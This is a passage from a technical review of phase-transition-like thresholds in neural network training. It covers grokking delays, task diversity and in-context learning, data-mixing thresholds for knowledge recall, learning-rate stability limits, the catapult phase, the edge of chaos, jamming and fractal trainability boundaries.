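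*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) complicates both predictions. It held the size of the weights fixed at four levels and tried four learning rates at each, with 16 seeds per setting. The delay grew exponentially with the size of the weights, but changing the learning rate eightfold changed the delay only about twofold. An exponential delay therefore does not by itself show that batch noise drove the escape.

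#### Differences between seeds

Random escapes should produce widely scattered delays. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), 20 of 29 seeds reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems between steps 2,340 and 4,760, and the other nine took between 5,700 and 46,880. If the times followed the exponential distribution of simple barrier escape, at most about a quarter of them would fall between any given step and twice that step, but about two thirds fell between 2,340 and 4,760. The simple version of the theory therefore doesn't fit these results, though a version with a long fixed period before escape becomes possible could.

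The split of the seeds into two groups depends on the accuracy threshold, so it may not indicate two separate phases. At 95% accuracy, the times form a single group. Some networks passed 95% at about the usual time but then oscillated, so they reached 99% later.

*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) explains why the delay differs between seeds without appealing to noise. It assumes that a network's alignment α with the right solution grows at a rate γα^(1+p), so alignment speeds up as it increases. When p = 1, a seed that starts with half the alignment takes about twice as long to reach a distant threshold. If this explanation is right, changing only the order of the training examples should barely affect the delay. Escaping the saddle in Montanari and Wang's example would likewise not require crossing a barrier.

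Repeating training with different random seeds can also help show whether the finished networks fall into distinct phases. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 50 networks at each combination of modulus and training fraction. Their order parameter measures how far a network's internal activity is concentrated in a few directions. At larger moduli, this measure rose more steeply near a training fraction of about 0.4, and their statistical comparison favoured a phase transition over a smooth crossover. The values near the boundary formed a single peak, with no sign of two coexisting groups of networks. The order of the transition remains unresolved.

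The single peak doesn't refute Rubin and colleagues' account, because their mixed phase consists of different neurons within each network, and every network could contain a similar mixture. The boundary's position is also uncertain, because each run stopped after at most 40,000 steps and delays lengthen rapidly as data become scarce. Some networks that Bi and colleagues counted as not generalizing might have generalized with more training.

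#### Network width

Rubin and colleagues' widest networks never learned the cubic part, so in their setting a narrower network is more likely to grok. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) looks for a threshold in the opposite direction, the smallest model in which all ten seeds generalize later than they memorize. Both results can be right, because a small network may lack the capacity to memorize first, which removes the delay, while a very wide one may fit the training data without learning the features needed to generalize. Rubin and colleagues held σₐ² fixed as they changed the width, and a different rule for scaling the weights could shift or remove their transition.

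Zhang and colleagues compared networks of three widths, from 32 to 128, and all of them generalized after almost the same number of steps. But they held the size of the weights fixed in those runs, which had already eliminated grokking, so the comparison can't show how width affects the delay.

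## Thresholds in task diversity and dataset size

Grokking experiments vary how much of one task's data a network is trained on. Researchers can also use task diversity, the number of different tasks in the training data, as the control parameter. As they increase it, some networks switch from memorizing the training tasks to solving new ones.

In these studies, "in-context learning" means solving a task from examples in the prompt, the input given to a trained network, without changing the weights. For example, a prompt might contain several pairs of x and y that follow an unknown rule, then a new x whose y the network must predict. A network trained on a limited set of rules can do this in two ways. It can memorize the training rules in its weights and use the pairs to identify which one applies, which takes few pairs but fails on rules outside the set. Or it can fit a rule to the pairs,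 which also works for new rules. Memorizing nearly always gives a lower training loss, so it is not obvious why a network would ever learn to fit rules instead.

### The 2023 regression experiment

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found a threshold between the two solutions. Each task was a random list w of eight numbers. A prompt contained up to 16 pairs of x and y, where x was also a list of eight numbers and y was the sum of its entries weighted by w, plus noise. Both solutions have exact formulas for this problem. The best memorizing estimate of w is an average of the stored tasks that gives more weight to those that fit the pairs well. The best estimate for new tasks comes from ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a linear rule.

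The main network, an eight-layer transformer, was trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, it performed like the memorizing formula, and with more tasks it moved gradually towards ridge regression. To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the batch size, so that each task appeared in more sequences. They found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, the extra data moved the network away from ridge regression. Above it, the extra data moved the network closer to ridge regression, even though the memorizing formula would have given a lower training loss.

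Raventós and colleagues infer that the gradual change would become a sharp phase transition with infinitely many sequences per task. Their argument resembles finite-size scaling, with sequences per task in place of system size, but a fourfold range of batch sizes is narrow for extrapolating to infinity. The threshold roughly doubled each time the problem's dimension doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold. In a smaller network, whose threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, adding layers raised it.

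### A solvable model with one task per dimension

In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) analysed the same kind of task in a single layer of linear attention. They simplified the layer so that training it amounted to ridge regression on about d² weights, where d is the input dimension. They then let d go to infinity while holding three ratios fixed: the number of pairs per prompt to d, the number of training tasks to d, and the number of training sequences to d².

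Their order parameter, g, is the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. Let κ be the number of training tasks per dimension and ρ the variance of the noise. If the ratios for prompt length and training sequences also go to infinity, with the second staying c times the first, then

g = (1 − κ)(1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) for κ below 1, and g = 0 for κ above 1.

The graph has a corner at κ = 1 but no jump, so the transition is continuous. The corner is at κ = 1 because below that point there are fewer tasks than dimensions, so the training tasks leave some directions uncovered. A random new task has, on average, a share 1 − κ of its squared length in those directions. Without noise, g equals that share.

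The corner depends on the last step, in which the prompt becomes very long compared with d. If the ratio of prompt length to d is fixed, g falls steeply near κ = 1 and then shrinks as 1/κ, so the change is a crossover even when d is infinite. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) also describes a crossover in the number of tasks per dimension, for answers that depend on one direction of the input.

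Lu and colleagues also trained nonlinear transformers with d = 20, 40 and 80. The curves of g against κ lined up, and g approached zero somewhat below κ = 1. This threshold has about 2,000 times fewer tasks per dimension than the one in Raventós and colleagues' experiment, because the two mark different events. The training tasks begin to cover every direction at κ = 1, whereas extra data stop favouring memorization at the higher threshold. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) point out in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* that the linear model can't show the second event because it can't represent the memorizing formula exactly.

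The model also has a singularity where the number of training sequences equals d². At that size, the network has just enough weights to fit every sequence, including the noise. With a vanishingly small L2 penalty, its test error becomes infinite there and falls again as data increase, a pattern called double descent. A stronger penalty flattens the peak. In four other architectures, the dataset size at the peak grew as a power of d, with exponents between 1.66 and 2.13. Montanari and Wang's threshold in samples per dimension has a different cause, since it is the point where a network becomes able to find a hidden direction.

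In these calculations, tasks point in every direction equally often. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, let some directions be more common than others and let the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Adding training tasks steadily reduces the error if the two kinds of task are well aligned, but can increase it if the test tasks lie in directions that are rare in training. The number of training tasks therefore doesn't by itself determine how well a network will generalize.

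### Four phases in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found two thresholds in the same network and traced them to different causes. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before. With ten symbols, a chain is a 10-by-10 table of probabilities. Gibson and colleagues drew K tables at random, generated every training sequence from one of them, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol. The networks used four strategies:

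| | Uses frequencies of single symbols | Uses frequencies of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizes | G1: predicts symbols that are common in the sequence | G2: predicts symbols that have often followed the current one |
| Memorizes | M1: identifies the chain from its common symbols | M2: identifies the chain from its common pairs |

They determined a network's phase by comparing its predictions with those of an ideal version of each strategy and by measuring its attention. First-layer attention to the previous symbol is weak in G1 and M1 and strong in G2 and M2. Second-layer attention to symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current one is strong only in G2, where the two layers form an induction head. They also measured how many positions each layer effectively attends to. In M2, the second layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence.

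That broad attention averages the codes for all the pairs into one list of numbers, the task vector, which identifies the chain. A later part of the network, the decoder, combines the task vector with the current symbol to make the prediction. Gibson and colleagues tested this by replacing the task vector from one chain's sequence with one from another chain's. The network then predicted according to the second chain's table.

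All the networks begin in G1. With few chains, they move to M1 and then gradually to M2. With more chains, they undergo a dynamical transition, switching abruptly from G1 to G2 after a delay that doesn't depend on K. In a reduced model with eight weights besides those for position, Gibson and colleagues show that slight statistical regularities in the sequences push two attention weights upward from zero. The loss hardly changes until both weights are large enough to interact, then falls steeply.

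### The first threshold: a race between circuits

The value of K that separates the two paths is about 94. At K = 94, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks that differed only in their seeds. Some formed an induction head early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

They explain the split as a race between two circuits. Suppose the network's prediction is a weighted average of the circuits' predictions, with weight θ on the first and 1 − θ on the second. Training raises θ when the first circuit gives the correct symbol a higher probability than the second does. The gradients that improve each circuit are proportional to its weight, so the circuit that gets ahead also learns faster, even if the other would eventually predict better. An induction head takes about the same time to form at any K, while memorization takes longer with more chains, so K determines which circuit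 usually wins. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) had already proposed an explanation based on learning speeds.

Gibson and colleagues tested the explanation with two interventions. Reducing the gradient for attention to the previous symbol slowed the formation of the induction head, and the threshold roughly doubled. Giving the network the identity of the chain sped up memorization, and the threshold rose tenfold. The first intervention is the cleaner test because it left the network's formula unchanged. The network could represent the same solutions as before, so only the training dynamics can explain the shift. The second intervention also changed the information available to the network.

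The runs at K = 94 fall into two groups depending on which circuit got ahead early. Two separate groups at one value of K can also be a sign of a first-order transition, but there is no evidence that the two outcomes are equally favourable here. With enough training, networks just above the threshold also end up memorizing, so the threshold determines only whether a network generalizes along the way.

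### The second threshold: a limit on what the network can store

Above the first threshold, Gibson and colleagues measured how long the generalizing stage lasted before the training loss fell below the best value possible without memorization. This time grew roughly as

(K₂ − K)^(−γ), with K₂ ≈ 7,000 and γ ≈ 2.

Ignoring an offset in the fit, a network trained on 6,300 chains would therefore take 25 times as long to start memorizing as one trained on 3,500. Above K₂, the network should never memorize, though no finite run can confirm this, and Gibson and colleagues fitted the exponent rather than deriving it. They also measured the share of chains that networks memorized and extrapolated to the point where it would reach zero, which puts the threshold at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates support a threshold in the thousands but don't locate it precisely.

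To find what sets the limit, they built a smaller network that contained only the memorizing circuit. Adding a layer to the part that encodes pairs hardly changed the threshold. Lengthening the task vector raised the threshold roughly exponentially until the vector had about 100 numbers, the size of a full probability table. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold tenfold. The main constraint therefore seems to be the decoder's ability to turn thousands of different task vectors into the right probabilities. A deeper decoder may also learn faster, so this experiment separates capacity from training speed less cleanly than the gradient intervention does for the first threshold.

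### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict a network's behaviour without examining its circuits. They treat training as a gradual weighing of evidence between the memorizing and generalizing formulas. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of memorizing are

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC.

Here ΔL is the amount by which memorizing lowers the loss on the training tasks, and ΔC is its extra complexity, calculated from the compressed size of each formula's code and data. The network's prediction is a mixture of the two formulas, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorizing. The constants α and γ, along with a third that sets how strongly complexity counts, come from fitting the trained networks. (This γ is unrelated to the exponent in Gibson and colleagues' work.)

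Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As N grows, the loss term catches up and the network shifts to memorizing. More tasks make the memorizing formula more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, so they delay the shift. It occurs when η = 0, at

N = (ΔC/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔC to ΔL would quadruple the time. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and predicting draws from urns of coloured balls. In regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. Networks with wider layers memorized more, which the fitted formula represented as a weaker penalty on complexity.

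In both this account and that of Gibson and colleagues, generalization can be temporary and lasts longer with more tasks. The accounts differ on what happens near each threshold. The log-odds vary smoothly with N and the number of tasks, so the formula gives a steep crossover and doesn't explain why identical settings with different seeds produce two distinct outcomes. Refitting the constants might account for the effect of slowing one circuit, but the formula would not have predicted it. The formula also has no strict limit on memorization at high task diversity. Memorization eventually takes over as long as ΔL is above zero, although Wurgaft and colleagues note that the wait could approach infinity as ΔL becomes very small. Measuring the delay at several values of K between 5,000 and 10,000 could help to show whether there is a finite K above which memorization never takes over, or whether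 the wait just keeps getting longer.

### The number and the similarity of tasks

A network may learn less from a thousand nearly identical tasks than from a hundred varied ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the similarity of the tasks separately from their number. The tasks were again linear rules, each represented by a direction in space. All the training directions lay within an angle φ of a fixed direction, so φ = 180° allowed every direction.

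Below about 120°, the networks did well only on tasks in the part of the space they had trained on, while above it they did about equally well on all tasks. Noise in the answers raised this threshold to about 135°. The threshold stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues varied the number of layers or the dimension of the problem. A 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere of directions in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, so the share of directions covered can't set the threshold. Their main experiments tested angles 15° apart, which limits how precisely they can locate the threshold.

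They then trained 480 networks on a grid of 12 angles and ten task counts, from 4 to 2,048. Some networks solved only their training tasks, some also solved new tasks from the same region, and some solved tasks everywhere. The boundary of the last group runs diagonally across the grid, so the number of tasks needed depends on how varied they are. The groups are defined by a chosen cut-off, a normalized loss of 0.01, so the boundaries between them could appear even if loss changed smoothly across the grid. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) instead measures diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces the tasks occupy, and finds that greater diversity can also speed up training.

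### Thresholds in data mixtures

A small, dense source of facts may make up only a few per cent of the data mixture used to train a language model. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people, then tested how many facts the models could recall. The control parameter is the mixing ratio r, the share of biographies in the training text.

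A model with 70 million weights, trained with 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing at ratios up to 0.25 and improved steadily above 0.3. A model with 410 million weights, trained with 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing at 0.3 and 80% at 0.4. The larger model was tested at ratios 0.1 apart, so the experiment doesn't show how sharply its recall rises. The change also appears in the loss on the biographies, so it isn't just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong.

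Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. Because every biography is equally common, each unit of capacity used to store biographies lowers the loss by the same amount until the model has stored them all. Each additional unit used for web text lowers the loss by less than the one before. A small model therefore minimizes its loss by learning only web text. Above a certain model size, an additional unit lowers the loss more when used for biographies, so all further capacity goes to them until the model has stored them all. The same switch occurs in a model of fixed size when r rises enough.

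Strictly, this calculation gives a curve with corners rather than a jump, because the model fills up with biographies gradually as their ratio to web text increases. The rise can still be very steep. If returns on web text diminish at the rate Gu and colleagues measured, and the biographies would fill 10% of the model's capacity, the ratio has to increase by only about 14% for the best model to go from storing none of them to storing all of them. If they would fill half the capacity, the ratio has to increase 2.4-fold.

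The theory also predicts how common a fact must be for a model of a given size to learn it. This threshold frequency should be inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power 1.283, and in an experiment with 10,000 biographies the measured power was 1.152. Discarding data can therefore help, because the remaining facts become more common. In the 410-million-weight model, keeping 56% of the biographies raised recall to about 40% of the full set, while keeping 62.5% left it near zero. Gu and colleagues expect the transition to be less visible in real collections such as Wikipedia, where different facts have different thresholds.

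### Which thresholds move with training time

Longer training affects these thresholds in different ways.

| Threshold | Effect of longer training or more data |
|---|---|
| Number of regression tasks (Raventós and colleagues) | No shift with four times as many steps |
| One task per dimension (Lu and colleagues) | None, because the model has no training time |
| About 94 chains (Gibson and colleagues) | Set by the early race, though networks above it may memorize later |
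| About 7,000 chains (Gibson and colleagues) | Fixed, but the largest number of chains that networks have begun to memorize rises towards it |
| Equal odds of the two formulas (Wurgaft and colleagues) | Moves to more tasks, ever more slowly |
| 120° of task variety (Goddard and colleagues) | Not tested |
| Mixing ratio (Gu and colleagues) | Falls very slowly |

The mixing ratio r has a threshold in practice, even if enough training would eventually remove it. At r = 0.2, the 70-million-weight model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. The number of training steps needed to reach 40% recall grew at least exponentially with 1/r.

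Researchers disagree about whether the regression threshold persists with longer training. Raventós and colleagues extended training of their smaller network from 500,000 to 2 million steps, and the threshold did not move. With up to 1,024 tasks, the network first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards memorizing. The training time before it turned back grew as the number of tasks to the power 0.47. By that rule, a network with 4,096 tasks should have taken about twice as long to turn back as one with 1,024, but it was still approaching ridge regression when training ended. Wurgaft and colleagues object that even with many tasks, networks drift slowly towards memorizing. However, their clearest evidence comes from the urn task, so it doesn't directly contradict the regression result.

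Cagnetta and Christensen's theory supports the idea of a moving boundary. They study a version of the urn task in which documents are drawn from D topics, each a set of probabilities for V words. Learning the training topics requires about DV words of training text, one for each probability. The amount of text needed to learn to estimate an unseen topic from the prompt depends on V and the length of the documents, but not on D. With many topics, the network therefore learns in context first and specializes in the training topics later.

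In this theory, the number of topics at the boundary is proportional to the amount of training text. With a vocabulary of 32 words, the boundary is at about 31,000 topics for a million words of text and 310,000 for ten million. One-layer transformers followed this prediction closely. When Cagnetta and Christensen plotted the loss on training topics against the number of training words divided by DV (the number of topics times the vocabulary size), the curves for different numbers of topics and words coincided. Specialization therefore takes the same proportional increase in data at every size they tested, which suggests a crossover. They conclude that in-context learning must eventually give way to specialization unless something limits the network's weights or its training.

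Gibson and colleagues propose that their second threshold comes from a limit on the weights. Cagnetta and Christensen searched for the best network size at each setting, which would tend to remove such a limit, so the two results are compatible. They also varied the amount of text and stopped each run at its lowest validation loss, so their boundary depends on the amount of text rather than the number of training steps. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) tracks the loss over training steps and finds that the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few tasks and falls throughout when there are many. It places the boundary between memorizing and generalizing where the test error is six times the training error, which it treats as a rough estimate.

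## Boundaries in hyperparameter phase diagrams

Researchers also draw phase diagrams of training settings, with a hyperparameter on each axis and lines between regions where training turns out differently. They choose a grid of settings, train one or more networks at each point, and reduce each group of runs to a number, such as the average final loss. They then draw a line where the number changes. In *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, Chanju Park, Biagio Lucini and Gert Aarts combined 12 learning rates with 12 sizes of starting weights and trained 100 networks at each of the 144 points.

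Some lines on a hyperparameter phase diagram are stability limits, beyond which gradient steps overshoot by more each time. Others approximate phase transitions that become sharp only in a large system. The rest are contours of a quantity that changes smoothly, like the 500-metre line on a map of a hillside. All three kinds can look equally sharp on a coarse grid.

### The stability limit of gradient descent

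The bifurcation described earlier is a stability limit. It occurs at a learning rate η of 2 for a weight w with the loss w²/2. If the curvature is c instead of 1, the loss is cw²/2 and each gradient step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηc, so the limit is η = 2/c.

With c = 10, the limit is 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.19, each step multiplies the weight by −0.9, and after 100 steps it has shrunk to 0.00003 of its starting size. At 0.21, each step multiplies it by −1.1, and after 100 steps it is about 13,800 times as large as at the start.

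On a quadratic loss with many weights, gradient descent acts independently along a set of perpendicular directions, and the direction with the largest curvature limits the learning rate. For a network, this suggests a limit of 2/λ, where λ is the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights. (Adam has a different limit, which matters for the loss spikes in the next section.) But a network's curvature changes as its weights move, so a run that starts above the limit can still recover.

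### The catapult

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out how this recovery happens in a linear network with n hidden neurons. In the simplest case, the network has a single training example, with an input of 1 and a correct output of 0. Its output f is the sum of n products of two weights, divided by √n, and the loss is f²/2. They measure the curvature by λ, the sum of all the squared weights divided by n. Each gradient step changes both quantities:

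f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

In a wide network f²/n is tiny at first, so λ stays near its starting value λ₀ and f follows the same rule as the weight in the quadratic. If η is below 2/λ₀, f shrinks to zero before λ has changed noticeably, which Lewkowycz and colleagues call the lazy phase. If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the catapult phase, f grows until f²/n is no longer small. The factor ηλ − 4 is negative, so λ then falls, and the loss can converge once λ is below 2/η. If η is above 4/λ₀, ηλ − 4 is positive, so λ rises along with f and the run diverges.

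For example, with n = 1,000, λ₀ = 2 and a starting output of 1, a learning rate of 1.5 is in the middle of the catapult phase. The loss rises from 0.5 to about 185 in five steps, then falls below its starting value by step 11. The curvature ends at about 0.12, so the network has moved to a much flatter part of the loss landscape.

Whether the catapult phase exists in an infinitely wide network depends on the order of limits. If the width n goes to infinity while the number of steps stays fixed, f²/n remains zero and every run with a learning rate above 2/λ₀ diverges. The output needs about log n steps to grow large enough to affect the curvature, so the phase exists only if training time grows at that rate. In this joint limit, Lewkowycz and colleagues find sharp transitions. The equations also imply that the transition at 2/λ₀ is continuous. When λ₀ is slightly above 2/η, the curvature ends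 about as far below 2/η as it started above it, so the final curvature has a corner at the threshold.

Lewkowycz and colleagues then trained ordinary image-recognition networks with a squared-error loss. They measured curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a small gradient step on one example changes the output for another. This eigenvalue stayed constant at learning rates below 2/λ₀ and fell below 2/η at higher ones, as predicted. The upper limit on the learning rate was about 12/λ₀ for ReLU networks, three times the model's value, and the model does not explain the difference.

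Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, measured the sharpness itself and varied the depth and width. They write the learning rate as c/λ₀, so the limit for a quadratic is c = 2. Two of their image networks had very different thresholds:

| Value of c at which | 5 layers, width 512 | 10 layers, width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| The loss first rises early in training | 2.82 | 36.75 |
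| The sharpness first rises too | 5.65 | 39.39 |
| The run diverges | 17.14 | 48.50 |

In the deep, narrow network, a learning rate many times the quadratic limit still lowers the loss from the start. The term η²f²/n in the linear model suggests why. It is positive, and it is larger in narrower networks, so it cancels part of the overshoot. When Kalra and Barkeshli set the initial output to zero, which removes this term at the start, the threshold for a rise in loss no longer depended on depth or width.

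These thresholds also vary with the starting weights and the order of the batches, so the lines in Kalra and Barkeshli's diagrams are averages over ten initializations. The spread is wider in deep or narrow networks. To find where large learning rates begin to reduce the sharpness, they averaged the sharpness over several initializations and found where the curve bends downwards most strongly. The bend stays near c = 2 but is broader in deep or narrow networks. This is consistent with a transition that becomes abrupt only as the width grows.

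### Order and chaos before training

A network can be in one of two phases before training starts. Suppose that two slightly different inputs pass through a network with random weights, and compare the signals they produce in each layer. The control parameters are the variance of the weights, σ_w² (scaled by the width), and the variance of the biases, which are constants added to each neuron's input. In an infinitely wide network, every layer multiplies a small squared distance between the two signals by the same factor,

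χ = σ_w² E[φ′²],

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function and E is an average over neurons. If χ is below 1, the signals converge and the network is in the ordered phase. If χ is above 1, they move apart until they reach a fixed distance, and the network is in the chaotic phase. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives the intuition that large biases, which both inputs share, pull the signals together, while large random weights drive them apart.

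The distance between the signals deep inside the network is an order parameter because it is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. The boundary is sharp only if the network is infinitely wide, so that averages over neurons don't fluctuate, and infinitely deep, so that the signals can settle. In ten layers, a small squared distance shrinks by about 10% if χ = 0.99 and grows by about 10% if χ = 1.01, so the two phases are hard to tell apart. In 500 layers, it shrinks to 0.7% of its original size or grows 145-fold.

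*Deep Information Propagation* (2016) shows that differences between inputs survive to a depth that becomes infinite at the boundary. When χ = 0.9, the squared distance falls by a factor of e every 9.5 layers, and when χ = 0.99, every 99.5 layers. Training requires these differences to reach the output, so a very deep network must start close to the boundary, while a shallow one can start farther away. The edge of the trainable region is therefore a contour that moves toward the boundary as layers are added.

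*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares the boundary to transitions in which a system can enter a state but never leave it. If two signals become identical in one layer, they stay identical in every later one. Finite-size scaling also works for this transition, which makes the comparison one of the best-supported uses of physics vocabulary for networks. But the result is for random networks, so it isn't evidence for or against a jump during training.

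Finite width also moves the boundary, in a direction that depends on how researchers average over networks. In a finite network, the factor by which the distance changes varies from layer to layer. If it is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the mean distance over many networks stays the same. But a typical network has about equal numbers of each factor, and 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so its distance shrinks. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculates that a typical network of width N with the tanh activation function reaches the boundary at a weight variance about 7.9/N higher than an infinitely wide one does, at a bias variance of 0.05. For N = 64 the predicted shift is 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14. The mean distance depends heavily on rare networks in which the distance grows, and the boundary based on the mean moves the other way. Caesar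 argues that this explains why earlier calculations and simulations disagreed.

The shift matters for training because backpropagated gradients follow the same statistics. In a width-64 network initialized on the infinite-width boundary, the median squared gradient falls to 8% of its value at the output after 96 layers of backpropagation. With initialization on the corrected boundary, it falls only to 83%.

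### The jamming line

Another boundary separates networks too small to fit their training data from those that are large enough. Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, compare it to jamming, the point at which particles in a crowded box can no longer avoid overlapping. They use a loss that is exactly zero when the network classifies every training example correctly by a margin of at least 1. Each example acts as a constraint, like the rule that two particles must not overlap. Gradient descent satisfies all the constraints if the network has enough weights, and otherwise gets stuck at a positive loss.

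As a network crosses this line, the loss rises continuously from zero, but the number of violated constraints jumps from zero to a sizeable fraction of the number of weights. Just past the line, the network misses each violated constraint by very little, so it nearly solves one equation per violated constraint. A network with N weights can generally solve at most N equations at once, so the jump has an upper limit of N. It also has a lower limit, because with too few violated constraints the loss would still curve downwards in some direction and training would not have stopped. In experiments with handwritten digits, the jump was smaller than N, as it is in packings of ellipses. In packings of spheres, the two limits coincide, so the jump is exactly N.

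For random data, the number of weights at the transition is proportional to the number of training examples, so both grow together in the natural large-system limit. For structured data such as images, the number of weights at the transition grows more slowly than the number of examples. Test error peaks near the transition, which is another case of double descent. The peak disappears when Geiger and colleagues average the outputs of 20 networks with different starting weights, so the high error there comes largely from differences between networks caused by their starting weights.

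### From lazy training to feature learning

The same diagram also has a line that does not mark a transition. The diagram's vertical axis is based on α, a number that multiplies the network's output. If α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, and the output is almost a linear function of the weights throughout training, which is called lazy training. If α is small, the weights have to move much further, and the neurons learn to respond to new features of the data.

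A network with one weight shows why this change is smooth. Let the output be f = α(w² − 1), with w = 1 at the start and a correct output of 1. Training ends at w² = 1 + 1/α. The neural tangent kernel is proportional to w², so it changes by a fraction 1/α of its starting value. The change is 1% when α = 100 and 1,000% when α = 0.1, with no threshold in between.

Geiger and colleagues place the boundary where the kernel's relative change is 1, which would be at α = 1 in this example. A cut-off of 0.1 would move it to α = 10. They describe the change between regimes as a crossover, and the contours they plot for other cut-offs have a similar shape.

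Lazy training and feature learning can nevertheless look like separate phases in the limit of infinite width h. The network becomes lazy if α stays fixed as h grows, but continues to learn features if α shrinks as 1/√h. These two limits describe different series of networks, and a series that holds α√h at an intermediate value stays in the middle of the crossover.

In Lewkowycz and colleagues' lazy phase, training is also nearly linear, but the phase ends when the learning rate exceeds a stability limit. Geiger and colleagues' experiments approximate gradient flow, in which steps are too small to overshoot. The edge of the lazy region in one diagram therefore can't be used to predict its edge in the other.

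### A diagram with a temperature axis

Park, Lucini and Aarts use more of the physics vocabulary. Like Ersoy and Wiesner, they use the ratio of learning rate to batch size as a temperature. Their other axis is the spread σ_W of the starting weights, which they use as a measure of disorder. They trained only the middle layer of a small tanh network, which has 512 weights, to reproduce the outputs of another network.

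Park, Lucini and Aarts identify three phases. At low temperature and with small starting weights, the network learns well, in what they call the ferromagnetic phase. With large starting weights, the neurons operate on the flat parts of tanh, where gradients are close to zero. Training then makes little progress and the final network still resembles the initial one, a state they compare to a jammed or glassy material. At high temperature, which they call the paramagnetic phase, noise prevents learning but quickly erases any trace of the starting weights. The loss is high in the last two phases, so they distinguish them by the correlation between the neurons' activity before and after training.

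Neither boundary is yet a phase transition in the strict sense. The boundary between the ferromagnetic and jammed phases comes from the distribution of tanh(z) for a random input z, which changes from one peak to two when the variance of z passes 1/2. But the distribution's averages vary smoothly with the variance, so the change in shape implies no singularity. The boundary of the paramagnetic phase is a contour where 68% of the networks satisfy a condition that the noise be weak enough. Requiring 95% or 99.7% gives different lines.

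The temperature axis is also ambiguous in these experiments. Park, Lucini and Aarts kept the batch size at 4 and raised the learning rate from 0.125 to 256, so a higher temperature always meant a larger step. The rapid rise in loss near a temperature of 1 could come from noise, the stability limit or both. Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate would help separate them.

They write that finite-size scaling would first require the right large-system limit. Simply widening the network leads to lazy training, which removes the dynamics they want to study. Until someone defines a limit that preserves those dynamics, the three phases are best regarded as regimes of one small network.

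### Fractal boundaries

The boundary between runs that converge and runs that diverge can be extremely intricate. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 272 weights on random data. He varied the learning rates of its two layers separately, plotting one on each axis, and used the same initial weights and data in every run. Most runs lasted 500 steps. He then zoomed in on part of the boundary, doubling the magnification about 50 times, and kept finding new detail over more than ten orders of magnitude.

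The fractal dimension measures this detail by how fast the number of small boxes needed to cover the boundary grows as the boxes shrink. Halving the size of the boxes doubles the number needed for a smooth curve, quadruples it for an area, and multiplies it by 2^D for a boundary of dimension D. The dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98 across Sohl-Dickstein's experiments, which included tanh, ReLU and linear networks, training in batches, and training on a single example. The boundary is smooth where the first layer's learning rate is nearly zero, because only the output layer trains there, which amounts to linear regression.

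For a tanh network, the weights after 500 steps are a smooth function of the learning rates. The boundary should therefore become an ordinary curve at a small enough scale, and it can be fractal at every scale only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Sohl-Dickstein's images reach the limit of the computer's numerical precision before they reach that scale. The detail is also specific to one set of starting weights. Averaging over 100 networks would blur it into a gradual change in the share of runs that diverge.

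Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, found the same behaviour with a single weight x and the loss

L = x² + a cos(2πx/ℓ),

which is a bowl with ripples of height a and wavelength ℓ. A slightly different learning rate moves the weight to a slightly different place, where the slope of a ripple may be completely different, so the next steps can diverge from those of the original run. Without ripples, the curvature is 2 and the boundary is a single learning rate, η = 1. With a = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.1, Liu found more and more boundary points as he refined the grid, with a dimension of 0.996. The maximum is 1 here, because only one learning rate varies.

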